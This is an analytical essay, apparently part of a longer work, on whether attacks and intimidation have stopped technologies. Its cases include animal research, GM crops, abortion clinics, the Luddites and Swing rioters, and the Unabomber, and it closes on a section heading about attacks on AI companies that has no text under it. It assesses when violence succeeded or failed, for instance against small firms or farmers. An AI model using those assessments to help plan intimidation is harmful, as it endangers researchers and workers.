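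Iberduero's successor, Iberdrola, received compensation for Lemóniz and for its share of Valdecaballeros. Electricity customers across Spain paid for it through a surcharge on their bills until 2015, so most of the financial loss passed to the public. Companies can sometimes pass on their losses in this way, which may be one reason why they are easier to push out of a project than governments.

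## Intimidation: attacks on biologists and medical researchers

In August 1982 the Spanish state committed to finishing Lemóniz, but it still had to find people willing to work there. A chilling effect, unlike coercion, can stop work even when the sponsor still wants it to continue. The phrase comes from American law, where it refers to people keeping quiet for fear that a vague law might be used against them. An attack may also make its victim give up, which is easier to observe than the fear it causes in others.

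The best evidence on intimidation comes from biology and medicine, where militants have attacked researchers and clinics for decades while governments have counted animal experiments, crop trials and births. We can use these records to check whether a person, a site or a whole field stopped work. A technology is in danger only if its field shrinks, though attackers tend to announce a victory when one scientist quits or one building closes.

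### Scientists who quit and scientists who stayed

In August 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who studied vision in macaque monkeys, sent an email titled "You win" to the Animal Liberation Front, a loose network of militant activists. He promised to stop experimenting on animals, according to Daily Bruin's *Researcher vows to stop using animals* (2006). American Scientist's *Winners and Losers in the Animal Research Wars* (2008), an essay by researchers whom activists had also targeted, reports that he faced insulting phone calls and demonstrations outside his home, and gave up after strangers began frightening his children. Also in 2006, militants mistakenly left a firebomb meant for one of his colleagues at the home of the colleague's elderly neighbour.

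This is a clear case of intimidation ending one person's line of research. Ringach's programme was successful and had funding, and his colleagues wrote in the Daily Bruin (*Discuss, don’t threaten, research*, 2006) that he had been "forced to abandon" it. But he stayed in science and became a public opponent of the activists. By 2009 he was on the committee of a group that defends animal research, and Speaking of Research's *Scientists speak out on Journals!* (2009) reports that he and a UCLA colleague, David Jentsch, had each published a piece on the subject in a scientific journal.

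Jentsch did not stop his research after someone burned his car in March 2009, and he organised a rally for animal research. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists, supporters rally at UCLA for animal research* put the turnout at more than 400, with about 40 critics demonstrating across the road. He told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that "being silent wasn't making us feel safer". When he received a death threat in November 2010, he was still studying addiction in monkeys, though he needed armed guards at home. But the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA researcher says he won't be deterred by animal activists' attacks* (2010) reports that some of his colleagues had changed their research or moved. Nobody seems to have counted how many did so, and the few people who spoke publicly may not be typical.

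The most dangerous of these attacks was on 2 August 2008, when someone firebombed the home of a University of California, Santa Cruz biologist who studied mice. He, his wife and their two young children were inside. They escaped from an upstairs window, and he injured his feet, according to Campus Safety. Another researcher's car burned at about the same time. Police treated the attack on the house as an attempted homicide, but the case appears to remain unsolved. The biologist kept his laboratory and went on studying mice.

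The Humane Society of the United States, which campaigns for animal welfare, contributed $2,500 to a reward for information (UC Santa Cruz, 2008). The gift was small, but it publicly separated the society from the attackers. Moderates often try to do this when they fear a negative radical flank effect, in which radicals' actions reduce support for moderates.

The attacks did not shrink American primate research as a whole, whatever they did to individual careers. Research on monkeys provoked most of the attacks at UCLA, yet Department of Agriculture figures show that laboratories used nearly 76,000 monkeys in 2017, then a record and about 6% more than in 2008. The United States has no national total of animal experiments because it doesn't count laboratory mice and rats.

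### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) tried from 1999 to 2014 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. The campaign combined lawful protest with threats and arson, but activists rarely attacked people directly and never killed anyone, according to *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020). In the worst attacks, in 2001, attackers assaulted two of the company's senior managers outside their homes.

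More than 250 companies cut their links with Huntingdon during the campaign. Early in 2001, an American investment firm rescued it when it was close to collapse. In July, the British government changed the rules so that the Bank of England could step in, reportedly hours before Huntingdon would have gone bankrupt, and the campaign never came as close to shutting it down again.

SHAC influenced those 250 companies mostly through coercion, as their managers decided under pressure to drop Huntingdon as a client. Huntingdon was already in trouble before SHAC existed. Undercover film broadcast in 1997 had shown its staff hitting beagles, and it had lost a great deal of business. Even so, SHAC's campaign probably came closer to closing a large research company than any other in this field. It failed because the government came to see it as a threat to the wider economy and intervened.

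In May 2007, about 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium in an operation against Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), a campaign to close the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences. British courts later jailed 13 people for up to 11 years. SHAC closed in 2014 and blamed government repression. Huntingdon was still operating then, and merged with several other research companies in 2015.

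If Huntingdon had gone bankrupt, most of its work would probably have moved to competitors. The Home Office's *Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals 2007* (2008) reports that 87% of the safety tests on animals in Britain in 2007 were done to meet legal or regulatory requirements. A drug company whose contractor closes still has to get those tests done before it can sell its drugs.

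### Cambridge and Oxford

Two British universities planned new animal laboratories at about the same time, and activists opposed both. Cambridge cancelled its primate centre in January 2004. The estimated cost had risen from £24 million to £32 million, and the university expected a deficit of £19 million over two years (Arthur, 2004, *Cambridge scraps plan for primate experiment centre*). The government had overruled objections from the local police and city council, who expected repeated protests at the site.

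The University of Cambridge's statement, *Proposed primate research centre*, attributed the decision not to build the centre to money. Intimidation could still have contributed, because part of the extra £8 million was for security. Without a breakdown of that sum, we can't tell whether Cambridge would have built the centre if nobody had threatened it.

The site was lost, but its funders did not abandon the research. The Wellcome Trust, the charity that had provided the original £24 million, said it would return the unspent money to its general research funds and continue to support work on primates. Colin Blakemore, head of the Medical Research Council, said in *Primate centre 'was set to fail'* (Fazackerley, 2004), "We might have lost the building but we will not lose the science." He had an interest in sounding defiant, and nobody has traced which of the planned experiments took place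 elsewhere.

Activists then turned to Oxford, where construction of an £18 million laboratory had begun at the end of 2003. The contractor withdrew in July 2004 after harassment and arson. Dolgin's *Oxford opens animal lab* says work stopped for 16 months, while Laursen's *Oxford Cagey About New Animal Labs* puts the overall delay at nearly two years. The university found another contractor, who reportedly wanted a higher price, according to the trade magazine Building. The BBC's *See inside the Oxford animal lab* says work restarted after the government took over the cost of security. The laboratory opened in November 2008.

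The research itself probably lost much less than two years. According to the University of Oxford's *Biomedical research at Oxford University enters new era*, the building was meant to bring together animals from older laboratories around the university. Those laboratories stayed open in the meantime, so scientists could continue working, though in worse conditions.

The main difference between the two projects may have been who paid for the security that the threats made necessary. Cambridge, already short of money, had to add it to the university's costs, whereas the state bore much of the cost at Oxford. The laboratories were also meant for different animals. Cambridge planned to house about 100 primates for brain research, the kind of work that arouses the most opposition, while 98% of the animals at Oxford were to be rodents.

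### A farm closes while experiments increase

In August 2005, after a six-year campaign by animal rights activists, the family that ran Darley Oaks Farm in Staffordshire announced that it would stop breeding guinea pigs for laboratories. The Independent's *Animal rights activists condemned as guinea pig farm gives up fight* reports that activists stole the remains of an owner's mother-in-law from a churchyard in October 2004. Manufacturing Chemist's *Closure of Darley Oaks guinea pig farm announced* (2005) reports that the owners were close to retirement but that the intimidation contributed to their decision. It therefore probably brought the closure forward, perhaps by only a few years.

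Ellefsen and Busher credit earlier campaigns with closing five other establishments in the 1990s, including breeders of cats, rabbits and beagles. Procedures using guinea pigs rose by 5% in 2007, according to Home Office figures, which is the opposite of what would be expected if the closures had left laboratories short of animals. That comparison is with 2006, however, so it would miss any fall in the first year after Darley Oaks closed. Guinea pig procedures fell by 29% in 2010, according to the UK government, but the use of rats, rabbits and cats also fell that year, so the closure of Darley Oaks almost five years earlier is an unlikely explanation.

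The national totals also moved the wrong way for the attackers:

| Year | Procedures on animals in Great Britain | State of the militant campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | About 2.7 million | SHAC in its first full year |
| 2007 | 3.2 million | Near their peak until the arrests in May |
| 2010 | 3.7 million | In decline |
| 2025 | 2.5 million | SHAC closed for 11 years |

Animal experiments increased by 18% during the seven years when intimidation was at its worst, and fell after it had subsided. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026) reports that the 2025 total was the lowest since the current law took effect in 1987. Better alternatives to animals and changes in how laboratories breed mice are more plausible causes of the decline than threats that had mostly ended.

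A chilling effect on a small specialism might not show up in a total like this. Breeding genetically altered animals, mostly mice, accounted for 37% of procedures in 2007, while primates accounted for about one in 800. If every British scientist who worked on primates had quit, the total would have fallen by only about 0.1%. The primate figures are more informative, and they don't show a collapse either. The use of marmosets and other New World monkeys declined from 1999 but jumped by 78% in 2010, while the use of Old World monkeys such as macaques fluctuated. Some scientists may well have avoided primates out of fear, but there were enough others to keep the work going.

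### Genetically engineered plants

Opponents of genetic engineering have mostly attacked buildings and crops. On 31 December 1999, members of the Earth Liberation Front, a militant environmental group, set fire to offices at Michigan State University. They wanted to stop a US government-funded programme that developed engineered crops for poorer countries. The fire caused about $1 million of damage and destroyed records, but the programme continued. A successor programme at Cornell University later helped produce an insect-resistant aubergine, which farmers in Bangladesh began growing in 2014.

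In May 2001 the same group burned down a plant research centre at the University of Washington in Seattle because it believed that a scientist there was genetically engineering poplar trees. He was mainly studying the genetics of conventionally bred hybrid poplars, and he lost little of his work. Colleagues who studied endangered plants and wetlands lost more, though the group did not object to their research. The university spent about $7 million on a new building, which opened in early 2005, more than three years after the fire.

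Neither fire stopped a field of research, but research on engineered crops did shrink in Europe. Researchers notified the European Union of roughly 250 trials a year in the late 1990s and only about a quarter as many in 2001. After a partial recovery, trials dwindled again in the 2010s. Activists destroyed many trials during these years. Marcel Kuntz, a French plant biologist, listed about 80 attacks on publicly funded experiments alone.

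Regulation explains the first fall better than vandalism. EU governments stopped approving new engineered crops from 1998 to 2004, so companies had little reason to test plants they could not sell. Most companies that replied to a survey for the European Commission, published in 2003, had cancelled projects, and they mainly blamed unclear legal requirements and an uncertain market. Public hostility to engineered food was one reason for the freeze. Destroying crops may have increased that hostility, but so did peaceful campaigns and a loss of trust in regulators after Britain's outbreak of mad cow disease.

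In Britain, completing field trials of engineered crops did more to stop the crops than activists' attacks on the trials did. From 2000, researchers grew the crops in more than 200 fields to see how they affected wildlife. Activists damaged some of the fields, but enough survived for the researchers to publish results in 2003. Two of the first three crops were worse for farmland weeds and insects than conventional ones, because of the weedkillers farmers used with them, and the government refused to allow those two. It approved the third, a type of maize. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, saying the conditions of approval made it uneconomic.

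Vandalism was a heavier burden on public institutes that kept going. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues calculated in 2011 that for every euro Swiss scientists spent on research in a set of wheat trials, security cost another 78 cents, while biosafety measures and government oversight together cost 48 cents. These figures cover only trials that went ahead, so they leave out the effect of rules that prevented others from starting.

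Engineered crop technology moved outside Europe. The German company BASF transferred its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians. By 2019 farmers worldwide were planting about 190 million hectares of engineered crops, hardly any of it in Europe. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants. If regulation was the main obstacle, European trials should recover once the new rules apply, even if some activists keep destroying crops.

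### Abortion clinics: a measured comparison

Attacks on doctors who provide abortions in the United States offer the best measurement of how intimidation affects a line of work, although these doctors are not technologists. Jacobson and Royer (2010), in *Aftershocks*, counted over 300 arsons, bombings, chemical attacks and murders between 1973 and 2003. The attackers clearly aimed to stop abortions, and detailed records show how many abortions were performed and where.

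Jacobson and Royer compared each of 140 counties with itself, before and after its first attack. Comparing them directly with quieter counties would have been misleading, because attackers chose large, well-off counties with many clinics. The researchers used counties without attacks to subtract changes that happened everywhere, such as new federal laws. The method works if the timing of the first attack was close to random. To check this, they looked for a build-up of local news stories about abortion before the attacks and found none. The results held when they compared only counties that were attacked at some point, and when they allowed each county its own trend.

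After an attack, the number of abortion providers in the county fell by 6 to 9% relative to the number of women of childbearing age, and the abortion rate fell by 8 to 9%. The declines lasted for years. Damage to buildings can't fully explain them, since attacks that caused costlier damage did not have larger effects, and abortions also fell in counties where women had plenty of other clinics. Fear therefore seems to have played a part, although the data can't separate doctors' fear from patients' fear.

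Only three of the 140 first attacks were murders or attempted murders. Local declines were much larger after these, but Jacobson and Royer caution against inferring too much from so few cases. No murder before 2009 closed a clinic permanently. In 2009, an anti-abortion extremist murdered George Tiller in Wichita, Kansas. Tiller's family closed his clinic, but another opened in the same building in 2013.

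Most of the abortions no longer performed in attacked counties took place in neighbouring counties instead. The rate of abortions outside hospitals fell by 3.85 per 1,000 women in the attacked counties and rose by about 2.5 per 1,000, after adjusting for population, in counties within 50 miles of an attack. The rise therefore offset around 65% of the loss, and the estimate is imprecise enough that it may have offset all of it.

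Births provide a separate check, because officials record them by where the mother lives, even if she travelled elsewhere. They rose by about 1% in the attacked counties between seven and 11 months after an attack, then returned to normal. Across all 140 counties, there were nearly 6,000 extra births and between 46,000 and 70,000 fewer abortions in the first year, so only about one in ten of the missing abortions led to a birth in the short run.

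However, the study can't detect a nationwide deterrent effect. If an attack in Florida made doctors in Oregon retire early, the method would count their retirements as part of the national trend and subtract them. The number of providers per woman fell by more than 40% from its peak around 1980, and nobody has established how much of that was due to violence. In a 2005 survey that Jacobson and Royer cite, 23% of clinics said at least one employee had resigned that year because of violence, harassment or intimidation.

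Decades of attacks had not ended clinic abortions in any state, but after the Supreme Court let states ban abortion in 2022, more than a dozen did so and clinics there stopped offering it. The number of abortions nationally still rose, to over a million in 2023, as women travelled or obtained pills by post.

Research may move less easily than abortion did, because a laboratory with specialised equipment and trained staff can take years to rebuild, whereas a patient can drive to the next county. But a patient has only weeks, while a research sponsor can wait for a new team to form and can look for one anywhere in the world. Research is therefore likely to move more slowly, but it can move much farther.

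### People who never apply

The hardest part of a chilling effect to measure is the loss of students who choose another subject. In the American Scientist essay, the president of Cornell University worried that attacks were scaring off researchers and students. A vice president at the University of Minnesota, where vandals had done more than $2 million of damage in 1999, said that people see such things "and don't want to go into science". The essay also quotes the website of a University of Michigan scientist, who warned applicants to expect threats from extremists and mentioned a friend whom the Unabomber had attacked.

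These are the impressions of people who had good reason to worry. A proper test would compare applications to the laboratories or subjects under attack with applications to similar ones that activists ignored. Nobody seems to have done this. The overall growth in animal experiments suggests that enough students kept entering the field, but it can't show whether the most talented ones went elsewhere.

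Surveys about the harassment of scientists have a different problem, which is that people with bad experiences are more likely to answer. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about Covid-19, and 15% said they had received death threats. The following year the journal *Science* contacted more than 9,000 researchers who had published on the disease. Of the 510 who replied, 38% reported harassment, ranging from insults to threats. If most of those who ignored the survey had nothing to report, the true share was far lower.

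The *Nature* survey suggests that harassment may silence scientists before it stops their research. Those who suffered the most abuse were the most likely to say it had greatly affected their willingness to talk to the media. A scientist can stop giving interviews but continue doing research, so a count of experiments or papers would miss this effect.

*The role of worldviews, radicalization risk factors, and personality in harassment*, published in January 2025, uses ideas from radicalisation research to examine the people behind the abuse, such as whether they feel unfairly deprived or see scientists as a threat. It notes that hostility to science, unlike most extremism, has no clear group identity or coherent ideology. If so, there may be no organisation to infiltrate, as British police did with SHAC, and no leaders who could call off the attacks. *Public controversy and citizens’ attitude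 formation about animal research*, from 2024, found that a single negative news report was unlikely to change people's views of animal research, but it advised institutions to take personal threats very seriously because hostile incidents had become more frequent.

### Laws, prosecutions and public support

Intimidation has repeatedly led legislators to protect the work that attackers wanted to stop. In 1994 Congress passed a law protecting access to abortion clinics, largely in response to the murder of a doctor, David Gunn, in Florida the year before, according to Smith College's *NOW & THEN*. In 2005 Britain made it a crime to threaten people in order to disrupt an animal research organisation, including by pressing its business partners to break their contracts. The following year Congress extended a law on attacks against "animal enterprises" to cover threats against people connected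 with them. Weeks after the Santa Cruz firebombings, California passed its own law to protect researchers.

New laws did not always help at once. Darley Oaks announced its closure only months after the new British offences took effect, and BioWorld said the closure cast doubt on the laws' effectiveness. Enforcement seems to have mattered more. Police recorded about 1,200 incidents connected with animal research in 2006, around a quarter of them criminal, and both lawful and unlawful protests declined steadily over the next four years. Ellefsen and Busher attribute much of this decline to arrests and heavy sentences, but also to limits activists set on their own actions. The fall in lawful protest supports the common criticism that these measures deter peaceful campaigners as well as criminals.

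The attacks also brought scientists together. The day after the guinea-pig farm's announcement, more than 500 British scientists and doctors signed a declaration in favour of animal research, according to CORDIS's *UK scientists issue statement in support of animal research*. In February 2006 hundreds of people marched through Oxford to support the unfinished laboratory, in a campaign started by a 16-year-old. *The Challenging Road towards a Unified Animal Research Network in Europe*, published in 2015, credits better-coordinated policing and "a collapse in public support for extremist activity" with reducing crime by animal-rights extremists across Europe.

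This protection lasts only if governments continue to provide it. In January 2025 President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the 1994 clinic law, and the Justice Department said it would enforce the law at abortion clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances". The National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report* found that more providers experienced at least one incident that year and that incidents were spread more widely across the country. The federation represents the clinics, and one year's figures aren't enough to establish that weaker enforcement was the cause. The next few years of data should give a better idea of how many incidents the law had been preventing.

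## Violence against technology in general: the machine breakers and the Unabomber

Most of the attackers described so far wanted one sponsor to stop. A few have wanted to get rid of a technology, which would mean stopping everyone who uses it.

If 20 firms use a machine and threats give each a 90% chance of abandoning it, the chance that all 20 give it up is only about 12%, assuming they decide independently. With 50 firms, it is about 0.5%. Real firms watch each other, so fear can spread among them, which helps the attackers. But competition hinders the attackers, because every firm that gives up the machine leaves more customers for those that keep it. Machine breakers in Yorkshire faced this problem in 1812.

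### The Luddites and the murder of William Horsfall

"Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology, but many of the original Luddites objected mainly to how employers used machines. The movement began in 1811 among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, whose trade had used knitting frames for about two centuries. They broke frames belonging to employers who cut rates or made shoddy stockings. In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) called this kind of tactic "collective bargaining by riot", and it sometimes worked. After the first attacks, Nottingham's employers recommended a return to the old rates for properly made stockings. The agreement seems to have held for the summer, according to Randall's *‘Engines of Mischief’* (2006).

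Yorkshire is a better test because the croppers there did want to get rid of a machine, the shearing frame. They were skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and the frame threatened to replace them. From February 1812, armed groups broke frames in small workshops around Huddersfield and Leeds. By early April, most of the small masters who had bought frames had lost them or taken them down.

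The large mills were harder to attack. On the night of 12 April, William Cartwright and a guard of soldiers beat off an assault on his mill at Rawfolds, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. Some croppers then decided to murder the owners instead. They shot at Cartwright and missed. Later that month they shot William Horsfall, who had invested heavily in the new machinery, and he died on 30 April. Horsfall had installed cannon at his mill, and the *Leeds Mercury* thought his killers had attacked him because they couldn't get at his property.

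Luddite Bicentenary's *30th April 1812* (2012), a blog post that openly sides with the Luddites, reports that Horsfall's family stopped using shearing frames at the mill after his death. The claim comes from a book by Frank Peel first published in 1880, nearly seventy years after the murder. If it is true, the murder made the family give up the frames, though other mills continued to use them.

The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington took to fight the French in Spain and Portugal in 1808, as Hobsbawm notes. Parliament had already made frame-breaking punishable by death. A reward of £2,000 tempted one of Horsfall's killers to inform on the others, and in January 1813 a special court at York tried 64 prisoners, according to an account reproduced by Dickens Journals Online. The authorities hanged three men for the murder and then, as Executed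 Today's *1813* recounts, another 14 on a single day the following week.

### What happened to the textile machines

Small masters in Yorkshire did not put their frames back, but the fortified mills never stopped using theirs. Randall explains that this defeated the croppers because, as long as the big mills could finish cloth more cheaply, a small master had to either reinstall a frame and risk another attack or lose his trade. Intimidating the small firms therefore shifted business to the owners the croppers most wanted to stop.

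The historian E. P. Thompson quotes figures of about 100 machine-driven shears in Yorkshire in 1806 and 1,462 in 1817, by which time about a third of the county's shearmen had no work. By the 1820s few croppers could find jobs in the woollen industry, according to Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*. In the cotton industry, Luddites and later rioters attacked power looms, destroying about 1,000 in Lancashire in 1826. The number of power looms in Britain nevertheless rose from around 2,400 in 1813 to around 100,000 in 1833.

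Violence did sometimes delay the adoption of a machine in one district. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* reports that riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies, which let one person spin many threads at once, out of general use there until the late 1780s. Hobsbawm thinks attacks by shearmen in Wiltshire in 1802 postponed mechanisation there too. Petitioners complained in 1816 that Trowbridge had had no shearing frames during the war with France but was now getting more every day.

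A district that resisted machines could also lose the work altogether. By 1816 competition from mechanised Yorkshire had almost destroyed the once huge cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia. That year Luddites wrecked more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat, who had invented the machine, moved production to Tiverton in Devon, where he had already bought a mill. Loughborough lost the jobs, many of his workers followed him to Tiverton, and the technology survived.

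### The Swing riots

Farm labourers had more success in 1830. That August, labourers in Kent began breaking threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). The unrest grew to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties by 1832, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. They don't seem to have killed anyone, but farmers received threatening letters signed "Swing", and arsonists burned many farms.

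Caprettini and Voth found good evidence that threshing machines helped to cause the riots. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes known to have the machines, compared with 13.6% of the rest. Machines might have been more common in parishes that were troubled for other reasons, so the researchers also compared parishes by their soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, although they had not been more riotous before.

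The authorities executed 19 people and transported 505 to Australia. But Griffin writes that threshing machines were not in general use again in many districts until the start of the 1840s, and calls this arguably the greatest success of the riots. In their 1969 book *Captain Swing*, Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the labourers' movement the most effective machine-breaking of the century.

### Fear or cheap labour?

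Besides fear, the farmers had a financial reason to leave their machines idle. Each parish taxed property to support people without work, so a farmer who replaced workers with a machine paid part of the saved wages back in tax.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three farmers split their parish's poor relief equally. A threshing machine costs £10 a year and saves £20 in wages, but the men it displaces need £12 in relief. If one farmer buys a machine, he pays £4 of that relief and comes out £6 ahead, while each of his neighbours loses £4. If all three buy machines, the relief bill is £36, each pays £12, and each is £2 worse off than if nobody had bought one. Yet a farmer who gives up his machine alone loses £6, because he saves £10 in costs and £4 in tax but pays £20 more in wages. The farmers in a parish like this might be quite glad if something forced them all to stop using the machines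 at once.

Some farmers did behave as if they were glad. An official in Wiltshire reported that where the mobs had not destroyed the machines, farmers had left them out to be destroyed. Collins, in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, adds that some parishes subsidised farmers who threshed by hand. After the riots, many farmers put their machines away to placate the labourers, and others did so because their landlords told them to. Collins links the faster spread of the machines after 1835 to growing demand for farm labour, and later to workers leaving the countryside. An 1834 law restricting poor relief may also have encouraged farmers to employ more people.

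Cheap labour cannot fully explain the pause, because labour had also been cheap in the 1820s, when the machines were still spreading. The riots best explain why so many farmers stopped using the machines in 1830, while the surplus of workers helps explain why they took so long to start again. Hobsbawm thought it impossible to say how much of the success was due to the labourers and how much to employers who themselves disliked the machines.

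Comparing parishes that rioted with parishes that did not would be difficult. Caprettini and Voth found that machines were associated with much less unrest near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. The riots were therefore probably worst where labour was most plentiful, and farmers there would have been slow to return to machines even without threats. Caprettini and Voth's data on machines also end in July 1830, so we can't use them to measure how quickly farmers returned to machines.

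The riots may have delayed the threshing machine by about ten years in parts of southern and eastern England. They did not delay it in northern England and southern Scotland, where it was already standard on most large grain farms by 1815. By about 1880, machines threshed nearly all the corn in Britain.

The labourers probably did better than the croppers because threshing machines were worth less to their users than shearing frames were (a low *V* in the bargaining formula for coercion). A mill owner without shearing frames could lose his customers to a rival, whereas a southern farmer without a threshing machine could hire men he would otherwise be helping to support. The farmer was also easier to hurt (a high *H*), since anyone could set fire to a barn at night.

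### Ted Kaczynski and the demand for publication

Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, attacked people he associated with modern technology between 1978 and 1995. Investigators called him the Unabomber because his early targets included universities and airlines. His 16 bombs killed three people and injured 23. The injured included a geneticist, a computer scientist, an airline president, students and a secretary. The three people killed, none of them a scientist or engineer, were a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and the head of a timber trade association, who opened a package addressed to his predecessor.

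*The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts that in 1995 Kaczynski sent a 35,000-word manifesto to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* and threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it. In it, he argued that industrial society takes away people's freedom by making them depend on large systems they cannot control, and denies them the satisfaction of meeting their basic needs through their own efforts. He argued that reform could not fix this because the parts of the system depend on one another, so the whole system had to be eliminated.

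The FBI advised the newspapers to publish, hoping that a reader would recognise the author. The *Post* printed the manifesto that September and shared the cost with the *Times*. Kaczynski's brother and sister-in-law recognised his ideas and his way of arguing, and the family contacted the authorities. Agents arrested him in Montana in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

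This was successful coercion of a sort, since Kaczynski demanded publication and got it. The newspapers had to give up only a few pages, and the FBI had its own reason to want the text in print. Neither condition would apply to a demand to give up computers. Publication also led directly to the end of his campaign, after investigators had failed to find him for 17 years.

### What changed in computing, genetics and forestry

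Publicity, however, was only a means to an end. Barnett, in *20 Years Later*, reads the manifesto as an attempt to rouse like-minded extremists to act. For that to work, people had to read the text, some of them had to believe it, and enough of those had to do something that actually held technology back. Research on terrorism separates attention from policy goals for much the same reason. The fields Kaczynski attacked show little sign of the last step:

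| Field | People attacked | What happened to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A shop owner, killed in 1985, and a computer scientist, injured in 1993 | The share of American homes with a computer rose from 8% in 1984 to 51% in 2000 |
| Genetics | A geneticist, injured in 1993 | The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, finished in 2003, two years early |
| Forestry | The head of a timber trade association, killed in 1995 | Logging in national forests fell by about two-thirds between the late 1980s and 1995 |

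The genome project is the most useful of these because its planners set a 15-year schedule before the attack on the geneticist Charles Epstein. The project finished early, so the attack can't have delayed the field's biggest project by much, though it may still have frightened people in the field. Epstein, who was injured, returned to research and later became president of the American Society of Human Genetics.

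Forestry is the only one of the three that shrank, but most of the decline came before the murder. Environmental groups had sued to protect the northern spotted owl, which lives in old forests, and from 1991 judges stopped many timber sales. The low harvests of the late 1990s were therefore mainly a result of these lawsuits rather than of Kaczynski's attack.

Kaczynski did get some influential readers. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage from the manifesto in a widely read essay in *Wired*. Joy considered Kaczynski a murderer and was a friend of the injured computer scientist, but he thought the argument deserved an answer. He proposed that scientists give up some research in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules). The essay was probably the best chance for publicity about the manifesto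 to slow a technology, because a respected engineer was repeating part of the argument to other engineers. It started a debate, but governments increased their spending on nanotechnology over the following years.

The killings may also have added little to the debate. Much of the manifesto's argument resembles the work of Jacques Ellul, a French philosopher whose book *The Technological Society* had been available in English since 1964. Ellul found a large audience without hurting anyone, and readers could discuss his ideas without first disavowing murder.

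### Attacks in Mexico and Italy

The clearest sign that Kaczynski inspired further attacks on scientists comes from Mexico. UnHerd quotes Sean Fleming, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who says that a group called Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS), roughly "individualists tending towards the wild", continued Kaczynski's campaign. It began sending bombs to scientists in April 2011. That August, one bomb injured two scientists at the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Higher Education. Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* (2025) reports that one man had light burns and the other a perforated lung.

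The group was particularly hostile to nanotechnology, but the injured men reportedly worked mainly on robotics and on helping new businesses. The institute kept teaching nanotechnology, and no Mexican laboratory is known to have closed because of the attacks. Nobody seems to have checked whether individual researchers left the field, so a small chilling effect is possible.

ITS and its offshoots have since claimed attacks in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece, and many more in Mexico. These claims are unreliable, because a group that wants publicity has a reason to take credit for other people's crimes. In 2017 ITS claimed the murder of a young woman on a university campus in Mexico City, but a court later convicted her boyfriend.

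In Genoa in May 2012, two Italian anarchists shot and wounded the head of Ansaldo Nucleare, a company that designs and services nuclear power stations. A court later sentenced each to more than nine years in prison. The victim recovered and stayed in the industry, and the company kept working on reactors abroad.

Italy had no nuclear power programme for the attack to halt, because about 94% of voters had rejected a return to nuclear power in a referendum 11 months earlier. They voted soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan, which had done far more to turn the public against nuclear power than anarchist violence could. The referendum result may not last, since in 2025 the Italian government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back, and Ansaldo Nucleare's parent company joined a new venture to study small reactors.

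### Has Kaczynski's influence grown?

The influence of Kaczynski's ideas has almost certainly grown since his arrest. Fleming argues that he appeals to very different kinds of radicals because he is hard to classify. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* divides American anti-technology extremism into the three strands in its title and attributes much of their growing overlap to figures such as Kaczynski.

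Far-right killers have also borrowed from Kaczynski. *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022), published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, notes that the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, that year quoted the manifesto's criticism of the left. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, had plagiarised it. Neither man was trying to stop a technology. Breivik attacked government offices and a political youth camp, and the Buffalo gunman killed ten Black people. Both used Kaczynski's criticism of the left for their own causes, so counting the killers who cite him would overstate how much anti-technology violence he has inspired.

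Some of Kaczynski's readers reject violence altogether. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a movement called Anti-Tech Revolution that wants to dismantle the technological system by legal and non-violent means. The movement shares its name with a book he published from prison in 2016. The institute also warns against confusing extremists with the much larger number of people who want stricter regulation of technology.

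Later events may also have done more than Kaczynski's bombs to spread his ideas. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that people can become desperate when they hear that AI is both disruptive and inevitable. If that is right, an old text about the dangers of technology would find new readers whenever a new technology alarmed people, and some of the recent attacks on AI companies might have happened without him.

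## AI development: what the record implies

Opposition to AI used to be peaceful. Fortune (2026) describes academics' open letters, a strike by Hollywood writers and think-tank reports about job losses, while executives promised to be responsible and kept building. Since late 2025, a few people have threatened or attacked AI companies and their staff. These incidents do not seem to have injured anyone, so researchers cannot measure how a death affects the technology. They can still study how the companies reacted and whether AI development resembles the programmes that stopped after earlier attacks.

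### The attack on Sam Altman's home

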